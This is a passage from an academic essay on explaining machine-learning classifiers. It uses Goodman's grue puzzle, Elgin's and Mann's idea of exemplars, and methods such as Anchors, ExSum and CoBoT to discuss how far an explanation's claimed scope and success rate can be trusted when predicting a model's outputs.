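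An object is grue if it is first examined before 2100 and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the same emeralds support both the conclusion that all emeralds are green and the conclusion that all are grue. These conclusions conflict over the colour of emeralds first examined after 2100. Examining more emeralds before then will not help, because each will be both green and grue.

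Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a person starts with. He defined "bleen" as applying to things that are blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own solution was that people carry "green" forward because they have successfully used it in predictions many times before. He called such words entrenched.

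The watermark classifier presents the same difficulty with ordinary features. An unmarked photograph of a robin with an orange-red breast also has the feature "orange-red breast or watermark", just as a green emerald is also grue. People therefore cannot tell from unmarked photographs, however many they see, which of the two features the classifier uses.

With only two yes-or-no features, it is possible to count the possibilities. There are four kinds of picture, and a rule can give each kind the label or withhold it, which makes 2⁴ = 16 rules. An unmarked robin with the label "robin" rules out half of them. An unmarked blackbird without the label halves the number again. These four rules remain:

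| Rule for the label "robin" | Watermarked blackbird | Watermarked robin, breast visible |
|---|---|---|
| The breast, whatever else is present | not robin | robin |
| The breast or the watermark | robin | robin |
| The breast, but only without the watermark | not robin | not robin |
| Exactly one of the two | robin | not robin |

A thousand more unmarked photographs would not rule out any row of this table, but one watermarked blackbird and one watermarked robin would leave a single rule. Anyone with access to the classifier can paste a watermark onto a blackbird and look at the output. This makes the classifier easier to study than emeralds, since an emerald in 2100 can't be examined today. But they have to suspect the watermark first, because the count assumes that someone has already listed the features that could matter.

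Entrenchment also helps less with classifiers than with emeralds. People find "orange-red breast" more natural than "orange-red breast or watermark" because they have long described birds by their plumage. The classifier learned its rule from a collection of photographs in which the less natural feature also predicted the label well. A viewer who relies on what has worked for birds will choose the wrong row of the table.

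### Rules about features that interact

All four rules in the table involve the breast, and three depend on how the breast and the watermark combine. A picture can exemplify an orange-red breast by containing one, but it is less obvious how it could exemplify the rule that either the breast or the watermark is enough.

Elgin's theory seems to allow it, because she holds that exemplified features can be relations and can have any level of abstraction. A worked problem in a logic textbook exemplifies the use of certain rules of inference. A geometrical proof exemplifies relations between mathematical truths that would have held even if nobody had proved them.

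An example must have the feature it exemplifies. A single labelled photograph can't exemplify the rule that either cue, the breast or the watermark, is enough for the label "robin", because that rule describes how the label varies across several pictures. A watermarked robin labelled "robin" fits the rule, but it also fits a rule that requires both cues. Four labelled pictures, one for each combination of breast and watermark present or absent, do show the pattern, so together they can exemplify the rule. The viewer also needs to see that the whole set is the example, which the layout can make clear, for instance with a grid that has the breast present in one row and absent in the other.

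This quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features that may all interact have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, more than anyone will study in a grid. If the rule is simple, a short sentence can state it instead. Mann accepts that some criteria cannot be visualised and suggests adding verbal explanations for them.

### The photograph and the field guide

Mann asks readers to imagine wanting to know why birdwatchers assign certain birds to a species that the readers have never seen. They first look at a photograph of one such bird among several other unfamiliar birds, without knowing that it is atypical. Then they open a field guide, where an illustrator has drawn a typical bird, emphasised its characteristic features and left out the rest. The drawing is plainly more helpful than the photograph.

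Roger Tory Peterson, the ornithologist whose field guides shaped the genre, defended drawings for this reason. He called a photograph "a record of a fleeting instant", which depends on the light, the film and the angle of view. An artist can remove clutter and show the distinguishing marks as clearly as possible.

Mann uses this comparison to divide examples into two kinds. A sample is an example that people can easily misread because it contains clutter or lacks the features they need. An exemplar is designed or chosen to make its relevant features plain. (Elgin uses "exemplar" more broadly, for anything that exemplifies.) The two differ by degree, according to how much additional stage setting people need to interpret the example correctly. An unedited photograph can be an exemplar if it is clear enough. According to Mann, most current methods of explaining image classifiers produce samples,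 and images synthesised to maximise the score for a class come closest to exemplars.

A less realistic picture can be more informative, like the idealised models that Fleisher defends. Elgin holds that an example may differ from the thing it represents in any respect that it does not exemplify. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) discusses a model of water dripping from a tap, which treats the water near the breaking point as a vertical line and ignores gravity. These simplifications reveal that drops of different liquids have the same shape when they break off. Similarly, a drawing that leaves out the branch and the weather may help a viewer see what many robin photographs have in common.

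A simplified picture is risky because it contains only what its maker thought important. De Regt (2018) raises a similar worry in a review of Elgin's *True Enough*. Elgin considers thought experiments superior to laboratory experiments because they are free of confounding factors, and de Regt replies that their implicit assumptions can be just as misleading. The drawing in a bird guide would be an excellent exemplar of what birdwatchers look for, but as an explanation of the watermark classifier it would leave out the watermark. A cluttered photograph would at least contain the watermark, and an attentive viewer might notice it.

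### One robin explanation, revised

Suppose a photograph shows a robin on a branch, with the photographer's watermark across a twig in the lower left corner. The watermark classifier scores the photograph 5, and a correct heat map assigns 2 of those points to the robin's breast and 3 to the corner. By Mann's standards this is a sample, because the marked corner contains both the lettering and the twig. Mann lists five desirable properties of exemplars, and each suggests a way to improve the explanation.

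An exemplar highlights the features it exemplifies. The designer of the explanation could add arrows pointing to the breast and the lettering, then show two altered copies of the photograph. Removing the lettering in one copy lowers the score to 2, while removing the twig in the other leaves it at 5. The copies separate features that overlap in the original, which colouring the heat map could not do.

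It also disregards inert features. The designer can delete the branch, the twig and the lawn, but the bird must still have some size and face in some direction. Mann recommends extra guidance for features that a picture cannot omit. The designer could write that the pose makes no difference, or show the bird facing left in one drawing and right in another.

An explanation should make clear which cases an exemplar represents. For the watermark classifier, a caption could state that any photograph with either cue gets the label and that photographs with neither do not. A real classifier would need a more cautious caption that describes the photographs on which somebody had checked the claim. Mann gives the example of a skin cancer classifier trained mostly on images of light-skinned people. Users may need to know that an exemplar of "melanoma" may not represent how the classifier treats images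 of darker skin.

Which features the exemplar should show depends on the context, including who will use it, how much is at stake and how much time they have. A developer looking for shortcuts needs to see the watermark, preferably on a blackbird, because its breast cannot be the reason for the label. Someone sorting their own unmarked holiday photographs needs to see only the breast. If they later add pictures from the internet, which may have watermarks, that explanation will no longer be enough, so the designer has to anticipate such uses.

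Finally, the features must be intelligible, which for Mann means that people can find them again in new images. "Orange-red breast" and "printed lettering" are intelligible in this sense, but "high values in pixel rows 180 to 210" is not, because the bird will be somewhere else in the next picture. People need not normally use a feature or have a word for it. For example, some units in neural networks respond where an image changes from fine detail to smooth areas. People don't normally identify birds this way, but they can learn to see such changes.

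The revised explanation consists of a drawing of a bird with an orange-red breast, a drawing of a blackbird with a watermark, and the caption. Someone who studied it would correctly predict the model's output for all five photographs in the earlier table, including the two watermarked ones that the reader of the heat map got wrong.

An explanation can have all five properties and still be false. If the classifier ignores the beak, a drawing with a neat arrow to the beak and a confident caption could be just as clear, relevant and intelligible as a true explanation. Mann's theory excludes such a drawing on other grounds, because an example can only purport to exemplify a feature that the members of the class lack or that the classifier ignores, but the viewer cannot tell this from the drawing. The designer can at least run the drawings through the classifier to confirm the labels and to find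 out whether a network trained on photographs responds to drawings in the same way.

Mann also does not recommend exemplars for every purpose. A class such as "animal" or "fruit" may be too varied for even several pictures to represent. An exemplar could also do harm. A Google app once labelled photographs of Black people "gorilla". Its developers needed to know what had caused this, but a picture designed to show the cause might be unacceptable to other audiences.

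### Objections to exemplars

Mann considers three reasons to think nobody could make exemplars for modern image classifiers. One is that the classifiers may use features too alien for people to recognise. Adversarial examples, which are images designed or chosen to make a classifier go wrong, seem to support this. Often the image is a photograph changed so slightly that people see no difference, and the new label the classifier gives it can appear random.

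Mann replies that people are sometimes better at understanding these images than expected. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), the psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone asked people to work out which labels neural networks had given to adversarial images, including some that look like meaningless patterns. Participants choosing from a limited set of labels tended to pick the network's label. Mann also cites work by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in which some adversarial images fooled people who saw them only briefly. Bau and colleagues (2020) found units inside networks that correspond to familiar concepts such as "snow" and "oven".

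Zhou and Firestone's result is good evidence that the networks' errors are not random from a human point of view, but weaker evidence that people can recognise the features behind them. With two labels to choose from, a participant needs only to notice that a striped pattern looks more like one object than the other, and would be right half the time by guessing. A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels. Participants could also pick the network's label from a general resemblance, without being able to say which part of the image mattered or what change would remove the label. The evidence from units is also mixed, as Mann acknowledges, because some units match no human concept and others respond to several.

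Mann concludes that it is too early to call these classifiers hopelessly opaque, which seems right. But Mann goes too far in adding that if their features did turn out to be unintelligible, probably no other explanation would work either. A mining inspector cannot see or smell the proportions of gases in the air, so they measure them with an instrument. Someone might similarly use software to measure a feature they cannot see, then apply a rule about it to forecast how a classifier will label new images, though they would need the software for each forecast.

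Another objection is that the features are too abstract to depict. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that deep networks learn representations of a class that leave out size, pose, location and rotation. No picture can leave these out, since every drawn robin has some size and faces some way. Mann answers that a picture can still exemplify an abstract feature, as long as the viewer treats the picture's particular features as irrelevant. To show that robins have beaks, an illustrator must draw a beak at some angle, but readers of field guides do not conclude that the angle matters.

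Goodman's swatch shows why this reply succeeds, since every swatch has a size and customers are not misled by it. However, readers of bird guides already know that a bird can turn its head, but not whether a particular classifier ignores the angle of the beak. The designer would have to test this on the classifier and then either tell the viewer or show several angles with the same label.

The last objection is that making an exemplar requires the understanding it is supposed to produce. An ornithologist can emphasise the right features of a robin only because she already knows them. Mann distinguishes examples that pass on what an expert knows from examples that help experts discover something. Elgin's mining inspector does not know which gases the air contains until the analysis is complete, and a pollster does not know what opinions the poll will exemplify. In XAI, Cammarata and colleagues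 (2020) studied the roughly 10,000 neurons of an image network partly by generating images that each neuron responded to most strongly, and learned from these images what the neurons detect.

We can know which cases an example stands for before we know what it exemplifies. If the inspector collected the air properly, he has reason to believe that it is typical of the mine, whatever it turns out to contain. Photographs drawn at random from those labelled "robin" would likewise be representative of that group, even if nobody yet knew which of their features mattered.

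This procedure cannot remove the inert features unless the designer already knows which ones they are. Automatically generated images may contain less clutter than photographs, but somebody still has to work out what they show. So the objection fails against examples in general but is partly right about exemplars. Researchers will often have to begin with samples, form a guess about the relevant feature and test it on altered images, because they could not draw an image like the watermarked blackbird until they suspected the watermark.

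## Stating where an explanation applies and how often it holds

Someone who has guessed which feature of an example matters still needs to know which other inputs the guess applies to and how often it holds for them before they can predict the model's behaviour. One explained photograph doesn't establish either. For example, "The classifier relies on the orange-red breast" could mean that every photograph with a visible breast gets the label "robin", that most of them do, or that this happens only on photographs much like the one explained.

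A claim's success rate depends on the inputs used to measure it, so the rate means little unless those inputs are stated.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, build both into their definition of a local explanation. For them it is a pair (R, g), where R is a region of inputs around the explained input x, and g is a simple classifier meant to imitate the model f inside R. Its local loss is the chance that g and f disagree about a natural input x′ from that region:

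L = P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ R)

The local mass, P(x′ ∈ R), is the share of natural inputs that fall in the region. If R contains only x, the loss is zero, but the explanation adds nothing to the output. If R contains every possible input, g has to replace the whole model. Useful explanations cover a region between these extremes, but most methods don't specify that region. LIME's linear formula implies a region around the input but doesn't give its boundary, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg could not determine what region a set of SHAP scores would correspond to.

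Explanations of a whole model also need a stated scope. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation relative to a chosen region of inputs, such as those on which people intend to use the model.

### Rules with conditions

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed explanations that include the conditions under which they apply. An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions are true of the explained input and nearly sufficient for the model's output. For the review "This movie is not bad", which the model rated positive, the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". If either word is missing, the rule gives no prediction.

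To find out whether a rule is nearly sufficient, the method alters the input many times and runs the model on the results. Let D be the distribution from which it draws these altered inputs z, and let A(z) = 1 mean that z meets the conditions of rule A. Precision is the chance that an altered input meeting the conditions gets the same output as the original, and coverage is the chance that an altered input meets them at all:

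prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1)

cov(A) = P(A(z) = 1)

The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds conditions one at a time. At each step it keeps the candidates with the highest estimated precision. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Because the method estimates precision from a sample, it guarantees only that the rule meets the threshold with high probability.

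The watermark classifier shows how this works. Suppose a collection of 1,000 bird photographs includes 200 of robins, 40 of them with the watermark. The breast is visible in 180 of the robin pictures, including 36 of the watermarked ones, and no other bird in the collection has an orange-red breast. A table records whether each picture shows the breast and the watermark, and somebody wants to know why an unmarked blackbird got the label "not robin". For tables, Anchors takes random rows and overwrites only the features that the rule mentions. This gives the following results:

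| Conditions for "not robin" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 100% |
| No watermark | 82.0% | 96.0% |
| No orange-red breast | 96.0% | 82.0% |
| No orange-red breast and no watermark | 100% | 81.6% |

To test "no orange-red breast", for example, the method marks the breast as absent in every row it draws. The 40 watermarked rows in each thousand still get the label "robin", so the rule's precision is 96%. That passes the 95% threshold, and the rule covers slightly more pictures than the exact rule below it, so Anchors returns it. The explanation leaves out the watermark, although the method has worked as intended, because all the watermarked pictures fall within the 5% of exceptions that the threshold allows. With a threshold of 97%, the explanation would include the watermark again.

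Under one rule that Ribeiro and colleagues found in real data for a model of personal income, people who never married and had no capital gain or loss earn at most $50,000. Under another, a loan to someone with a credit score of 649 or less will turn out bad. Both rules are short enough to remember and apply.

Anchors can also be too specific to help with other inputs. For one person in the income data, the model predicted a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, which is close to its decision boundary. The anchor for this prediction needed nine conditions, including age range, occupation, race and country. It shows that the prediction is fragile, but few other people will meet all nine conditions. In the extreme case, a rule can list every feature of the input, and *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that such a rule trivially has a precision of 1.

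### Altered inputs and natural inputs

An anchor's precision measures how often its rule is right on the altered inputs that the method generated, but people usually want to predict outputs for inputs they come across. The rule's accuracy on those inputs can be higher or lower than its precision. In the bird collection, only 4 of the 820 actual pictures without a visible breast carry the watermark, so the rule is correct for about 99.5% of them, compared with its precision of 96%. It would be correct for about 90% on a website where a tenth of such pictures carry the watermark, and for none on the photographer's own site, where every picture is watermarked.

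With text, the alterations can also hide part of what a rule depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the words outside the rule with similar words of the same grammatical type, so "not" and "bad" stay next to each other in every altered version of "This movie is not bad". A natural review such as "The plot is not original and the acting is bad" meets the rule's conditions because it contains both words, but a competent model would probably rate it negative. The rule's real scope is closer to reviews containing the phrase "not bad" than to all reviews containing both words.

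*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the official implementation for text uses a different sampling distribution from the one in the original paper. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes a version that replaces removed words with a placeholder for an unknown word. A film review made up mostly of placeholders is unlike a real one, so high precision on such reviews is weak evidence of high precision on ordinary ones.

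For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some regions of the photograph and replaced the rest with parts of another picture. They called the resulting distribution of images "quite unrealistic". A network still gave the label "beagle" to a dog's face on a human body or under water, which shows that it does not need to see a dog's legs, but people will rarely see such pictures. *GANchors* (2019) used a generative model to try to produce more natural images.

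The best evidence that anchors carry over to natural inputs comes from tabular data. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for three types of model on each of three datasets, then applied them automatically to real records they had set aside. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and fell below the 95% target in two of the nine combinations of model and dataset. When they applied LIME's linear formulas in the same way to every record, regardless of its distance from the explained input, average precision ranged from 65.7% to 81.0%. Much of the anchors' advantage comes from making no prediction for most records, since the average anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of them.

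These results are encouraging, but tabular data is the easiest case because Anchors builds its altered rows from real records. The figures are also averages over many rules, so an individual rule could do much worse.

Several anchors together can cover more of a model's behaviour than one. For one model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, the average anchor covered 4.8% of the records, while ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half. A person who learned all ten would still be unable to use them to predict the model's output for the other half.

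### Checking and guaranteeing a stated scope

A narrow scope makes a rule hard to check. If an anchor covers 1.1% of records, an auditor would have to collect roughly 9,100 records to find 100 that it applies to. The problem grows quickly with the number of features. If a rule limits each of 30 independent features to a range that contains half of all inputs, it applies to about one input in a billion (1 in 2³⁰). Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that auditors who see only a model's outputs and explanations for randomly drawn inputs need more data as the regions where each explanation applies shrink, often far more than they could collect.

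An auditor who can run the model can also generate inputs inside the region. This removes the shortage of data but again raises the question of whether those inputs resemble natural ones.

Some methods avoid sampling by proving that an output cannot change within a stated region. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) does this for neural additive models, which add up separate contributions from single features or small groups of features. Each explanation lists features that, if held fixed, guarantee the output however the other features vary within the region. On a heart disease dataset, the explanations had to fix an average of 29.1% of the features when the others could vary only slightly, and 61.2% when the others could take any value in the range of the training data. Allowing more variation thus made the explanations about twice as long. People would find the longer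 explanations harder to remember, and fewer new patients would match the fixed values.

The guarantees also differ in whether they concern one input or the whole model. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of an applicant whose income falls below a loan model's threshold. Income explains this refusal well, because the model would probably refuse anyone else with the same income. But income alone does not predict the decision for every applicant, since the model may refuse people with higher incomes because of their debts. A global explanation therefore groups all applicants by the chosen features and measures how consistently the model treats each group.

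Statistical guarantees can also fail when an algorithm picks the inputs. *CONFEX* (2025) applies conformal prediction to counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different output. Conformal prediction gives each input a set of labels that contains the correct one at a stated rate, such as 90%. This rate holds on average if new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data, but a search for counterfactuals can pick unusual inputs, for which it may not hold. Guaranteeing the exact rate for every individual input requires further assumptions, unless the inputs are discrete.

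Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, address the more basic question of whether people learn anything about a model from an explanation that they had not already learned from its output. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what people know about it, and remove those that would give a different output for the explained input. Then they remove those that would have a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels. The count of sixteen possible rules for the bird classifier used similar reasoning, since each labelled picture was useful only if it eliminated some of the rules.

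Günther and colleagues show that, by this standard, neither SHAP scores nor anchors are informative about decision trees of unlimited size. This is compatible with the high precision of anchors on real records, because a large enough tree can isolate any finite list of inputs in tiny regions and give them any labels while barely changing the precision of a rule that covers them. An anchor with 95% precision therefore cannot settle the output for a particular input it covers, but it can still support forecasts about inputs drawn at random from the distribution used to measure its precision.

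They also found conditions under which explanations become informative. For example, SHAP scores and anchors are informative about shallow trees, so a developer could disclose that the model is simple. The developer could instead state a region around the input within which the explanation stays the same. Either disclosure gives people information that the explanation of a single input lacks.

### Rules about attribution scores

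Anchors describes a model's outputs, but many explanations consist of attribution scores, and people generalise from those too. Zhou and colleagues' framework, ExSum, makes such generalisations precise enough to check. An ExSum rule has two functions of a word u in a particular sentence. The applicability function a(u) is 1 if the rule covers the word and 0 otherwise. The behaviour function b(u) gives the range the rule predicts for the word's attribution score, e(u).

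Zhou and colleagues judge a rule by three measures. Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies. Validity is the share of covered words whose scores fall in the predicted range. Sharpness is the chance that the score of a random word u′, which the rule need not cover, falls outside that range:

coverage = P(a(u) = 1)

validity = P(e(u) ∈ b(u) | a(u) = 1)

sharpness = P(e(u′) ∉ b(u) | a(u) = 1)

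Sharpness prevents people from making a rule look good by widening the range it predicts. Scores run from −1 to 1, so a rule that predicted a score between −1 and 1 would always be right but have a sharpness of zero.

The inference from "memorable" to more positive words can be written as a rule in which a(u) is 1 for every word rated above "memorable" and b(u) is the range from 0.48 to 1. The rule covers 1.6% of words. Its sharpness is 99.8%, because only 0.2% of all words score in that range, but its validity is 3.1%, because few of the words it covers do. Words rated above "memorable" are about 15 times as likely as a random word to score in the range, so the inference reflects a real tendency, but a forecast based on it would nearly always be wrong.

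Widening the range to [−0.01, 1] raises validity to 90.4% and lowers sharpness to 28.6%. Since 71.4% of all words score in this range, knowing that a word is strongly positive improves the forecast by only 19 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues then measured what readers might learn from 1, 10 or 30 explained reviews, using three programmed methods of forming rules instead of human participants. The first starts with an expectation, such as that stop words (like "the" and "of") have scores near zero, and adjusts it to fit the examples. The second ignores expectations and uses the range containing the middle 90% of the observed scores. The third makes a separate rule for every word in the examples. The table gives validity, then sharpness, each averaged over five random selections of reviews.

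| How the rule is formed | 1 review | 10 reviews | 30 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation, positive words | 63%, 57% | 71%, 52% | 66%, 56% |
| Expectation, stop words | 58%, 53% | 56%, 56% | 57%, 55% |
| Observed range, positive words | 45%, 56% | 75%, 32% | 82%, 26% |
| Observed range, stop words | 73%, 33% | 84%, 25% | 86%, 24% |
| Separate rule for each word | 41%, 68% | 68%, 48% | 78%, 39% |

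More examples hardly improved the rules that began with an expectation, because the expectation was wrong and the method only adjusted it. The rules based on observed ranges became more valid, mostly by becoming less sharp. Separate rules for each word lost less sharpness, but 30 reviews produced over 500 of them, too many for anyone to remember, and they covered only about half of the words in new reviews. Similar words also often had very different ranges.

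To find out how much better a careful analyst could do, Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules by hand, which together covered every word. They used 300 reviews and software that tuned the ranges. On 1,910 held-out reviews, validity was 89.4% and sharpness was 26.2%. That sharpness means a random word's score would have fallen in the predicted range 73.8% of the time, so the rules beat chance by about 16 points. The model may treat words differently in different sentences. If so, no short list of rules about single words could be both valid and sharp.

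The summary still helped show where the analysts' expectations were wrong. They had expected stop words to score between −0.05 and 0.05, but only 64% did. The scores also skewed positive. SHAP measures a word's contribution partly by masking it, and masking a stop word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which the model tends to rate more negatively. Negative adjectives were the easiest words to describe, with a sharpness of 83.5% at about 92% validity.

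### From scores to outputs

An ExSum rule predicts attribution scores, so a person can know a valid rule and still be unable to forecast the model's output. For example, a ten-word review might contain eight stop words, one strongly positive word and one word without sentiment. On average, the nine-rule summary puts the scores of stop words between −0.07 and 0.12, strongly positive words between 0.01 and 1, and words without sentiment between −0.15 and 0.15. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this review and its average output. If every word stays within its range, the total could be anything from −0.70 to 2.11, so a person cannot tell from the rules whether the words make the rating more positive or more negative than average. If each range holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten hold only about 35% of the time.

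Some rules also need information that a forecaster would not have. Zhou and colleagues wrote a second summary for a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. One of its rules says that if a word appears in both questions, its two scores will be close. To use this rule on a new pair, a person would already have to know one of the scores. Getting that score means running the model and the explanation method on the pair, which would also give them the model's output.

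Zhou and colleagues chose to describe explanations rather than outputs because this can show whether a model is right for the right reasons. This approach suits a developer who can run the explanation method at any time. Someone who must forecast the model's behaviour on an unseen input also needs a rule that connects the scores to the output. That rule is easy to state for the watermark classifier, because each cue always adds the same number of points and the label depends only on the total. Rules this precise would allow forecasts, but the ranges found for the review model are too wide to do so.

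### Making explanations testable

Philosophers of science want explanations to come with a scope and a rate for a more general reason, so that other people can find out whether the explanations are wrong. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that scientists should hold explanations based on XAI to the same standard as other scientific explanations. The explanation must be precise enough for somebody to say under what conditions they would reject it. Otherwise it may be what critics of evolutionary biology call a "just so story", an account that someone could invent for any result.

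They are mainly concerned with explanations of the world that scientists reach using a model, such as why a tumour develops, but the argument applies at least as well to explanations of the model itself. "The classifier looks at the breast" fits almost any heat map with some colour near the middle of the bird. "At least 95% of photographs with a visible orange-red breast get the label 'robin'" is easier to reject, because if it were true, five or more failures among 20 randomly chosen such photographs would happen less than 0.3% of the time.

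A single failure would not refute the 95% claim, which is one reason to prefer Boge and Mosig's account of testing to Karl Popper's idea that science advances by falsifying theories. On their account, evidence raises or lowers the probability of an explanation by degrees, and the best evidence is a result that one explanation predicts and its rival rules out. They measure how well a hypothesis H explains evidence E by

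[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

which runs from −1 to 1. (They write the formula with background knowledge included.) Suppose two people disagree about whether the watermark's lettering or the twig behind it made the watermark classifier label a blackbird "robin", and at first both explanations seem equally likely. Someone removes the lettering and leaves the twig. If the chance that the label disappears is 95% on the first account and 5% on the second, its disappearance gives the lettering a score of 0.9 and the twig a score of −0.9.

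Boge and Mosig describe a similar test by Schuhmacher and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to recognise images of tissue containing tumours. The regions highlighted by an activation map suggested that the network had learned to find cancerous cells, but it might have been responding to something else, such as bright pixels. To check, the researchers stained the same tissue samples with dyes that pathologists use to identify tumours, and the highlighted regions matched the staining. This supports the explanation for those samples, but it does not show how often the regions would match in tissue from other hospitals.

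Checking whether an explanation agrees with what experts already believe is a weaker test. In work by Wagner and colleagues (2023), heat maps for a type of tumour highlighted regions that doctors already associated with it. Boge and Mosig point out that doctors had used the same knowledge to interpret the maps, so the agreement could not test the interpretation. Zhou and colleagues avoided a similar problem by measuring the validity of their rules on reviews they had not used to write them.

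### A theory of a model

In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues propose going beyond testing individual explanations by building a theory of the whole model from rules. They follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning ones that fit everything observable. Scientists may then choose between adequate theories on practical grounds, such as simplicity.

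For Müller and colleagues, an empirically adequate theory of a classifier must agree with every output observed so far, predict outputs for unseen inputs well enough for its user, and allow an algorithm to revise it when a new output contradicts it. A collection of anchors may not meet these requirements, because two anchors can predict different outputs for the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues think such conflicts are unlikely and suggest alerting the user when one occurs.

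Müller and colleagues' algorithm, CoBoT, builds its theory from boxes, each of which specifies a label and ranges for particular features. For each observed input, an attribution method such as LIME picks out the most important features, and CoBoT puts the input in a box for those features. It merges neighbouring boxes with the same label if the merged box does not overlap any other box for the same features. When a new input falls in a box with the wrong label, CoBoT breaks up that box and rebuilds it from the inputs inside. No box extends beyond the observed values, so the theory does not apply to inputs unlike those observed.

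In one experiment, a network sorted abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes based on seven measurements. After 1,671 inputs, the theory had 72 boxes, each using at most two features. Of new inputs, 89% fell into a box and 87% fell into one with the right label. More detailed boxes can be worse, as another experiment, on dry beans, shows. With up to two features per box, the theory was right about 94% of new inputs, but with up to six it was right about only 74%, probably because it had too few observations to fill the larger number of boxes.

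These figures overstate how well a person could forecast with the theory. To find the right box for a new input, the algorithm uses the features that were important for the model's output, which it identifies by running the model and then the attribution method. Someone who has only the boxes and the new input's measurements cannot tell which set of boxes to use.

The features that an attribution method marks as important may themselves reveal the label. When Müller and colleagues used LIME with up to four features on the abalone data, accuracy rose to 98%, but the theory had only 13 boxes for 12 sets of features. At least 11 of those sets therefore had a single box and a single label, so knowing which features LIME had picked was nearly enough to know the output. A fairer test of whether the theory helps people predict unseen cases would give them the boxes and the measurements but withhold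 the selected features, because the attribution method selects them after the model has produced its output.

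## What people add when they generalise from an explanation

Most explanations come without a stated scope or success rate, so people who use one to predict other outputs have to guess what is missing. They tend to look for a single pattern that covers every case and to expect the model to classify things as they would. Both habits often lead to correct predictions, which makes it harder to notice when they fail.

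### Gaps in an explanation

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) examines which parts of an explanation people are likely to guess. It draws on research into how people explain human behaviour to argue that a complete explanation covers what in the input or the training data affected the model, how the model represents it internally, and what change would have led to a different output. Most explanation methods provide only some of this information.

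Suppose a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an attribution method marks "Mexican" as important. One reader may assume the model responds to the country, and think of replacing the word with "Indian". Another may assume it responds to the kind of food, and think of replacing the word with "fish". The marked word fits both assumptions, but the readers may predict different outputs for other reviews.

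Methods that describe a model's internal state may not show what in the input caused it. Such a method might find that a network detected whiskers in a photograph of a cat. The viewer will probably assume that the network responded to the cat's whiskers, but it may have responded to long blades of grass. If it was the grass, the viewer will make wrong predictions about pictures with similar grass and no whiskers.

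For Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation succeeds if it gives people a coherent mental model, a set of beliefs about the system that no further output contradicts. This resembles the philosophical view that understanding includes the ability to judge similar cases. They consider faithfulness helpful but not necessary, partly because people usually cannot independently check whether an explanation is faithful, though they can check whether new outputs contradict their beliefs.

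Whether people find a contradiction depends on where they look. Among the 1,000 bird photographs from the earlier Anchors example, the belief that the watermark classifier relies only on the breast gives the wrong label for just four. Someone who checked 100 photographs at random would have about a 66% chance of seeing none of the four, whereas checking a single watermarked blackbird would expose the mistake. Jacovi and colleagues accept a belief as correct enough if a sufficient search finds no contradiction, and leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is sufficient.

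A contradiction does not show people which of their beliefs is wrong. Someone who sees the label "robin" on a watermarked blackbird may conclude that the classifier responds to twigs. Jacovi and colleagues therefore recommend interactive explanations, which let people revise their beliefs and test them again on altered inputs.

### Looking for a broad pattern

Jacovi and colleagues' readers are imaginary, but psychologists have studied how real people generalise when they try to explain something. Williams and Lombrozo found in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010) that explaining encourages people to look for broad patterns. Their participants studied eight labelled pictures of two invented types of robot, glorps and drents. Most glorps had square bodies and most drents had round ones, a pattern that held for six of the eight robots. All the glorps had pointed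 feet and all the drents had flat feet, but this pattern was harder to see because every robot's feet were shaped differently.

Some participants explained why particular robots might belong to their type, while others spent the same time on a different task. Everyone then classified new robots and reported any difference they had noticed between the types.

| Comparison task | Explainers who reported the foot rule | Others who reported it |
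|---|---|---|
| Describing each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thinking aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Studying freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

In the first experiment, the explainers were also better at classifying robots with foot shapes they had never seen. The describers had mentioned feet more often, so paying attention to the feet was not enough to find the rule. Williams and Lombrozo think that explaining something means presenting it as an instance of a general pattern, so people who are explaining look for a pattern that covers as many cases as possible. But the explainers were worse than the describers at recognising most of the original robots afterwards.

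These results suggest that people might learn more about a classifier by trying to explain its labels themselves than by just looking at labelled pictures. They are weaker evidence about heat maps and other ready-made explanations, because the participants had to produce their own. Most of the explainers still missed the rule, even though it held for every robot.

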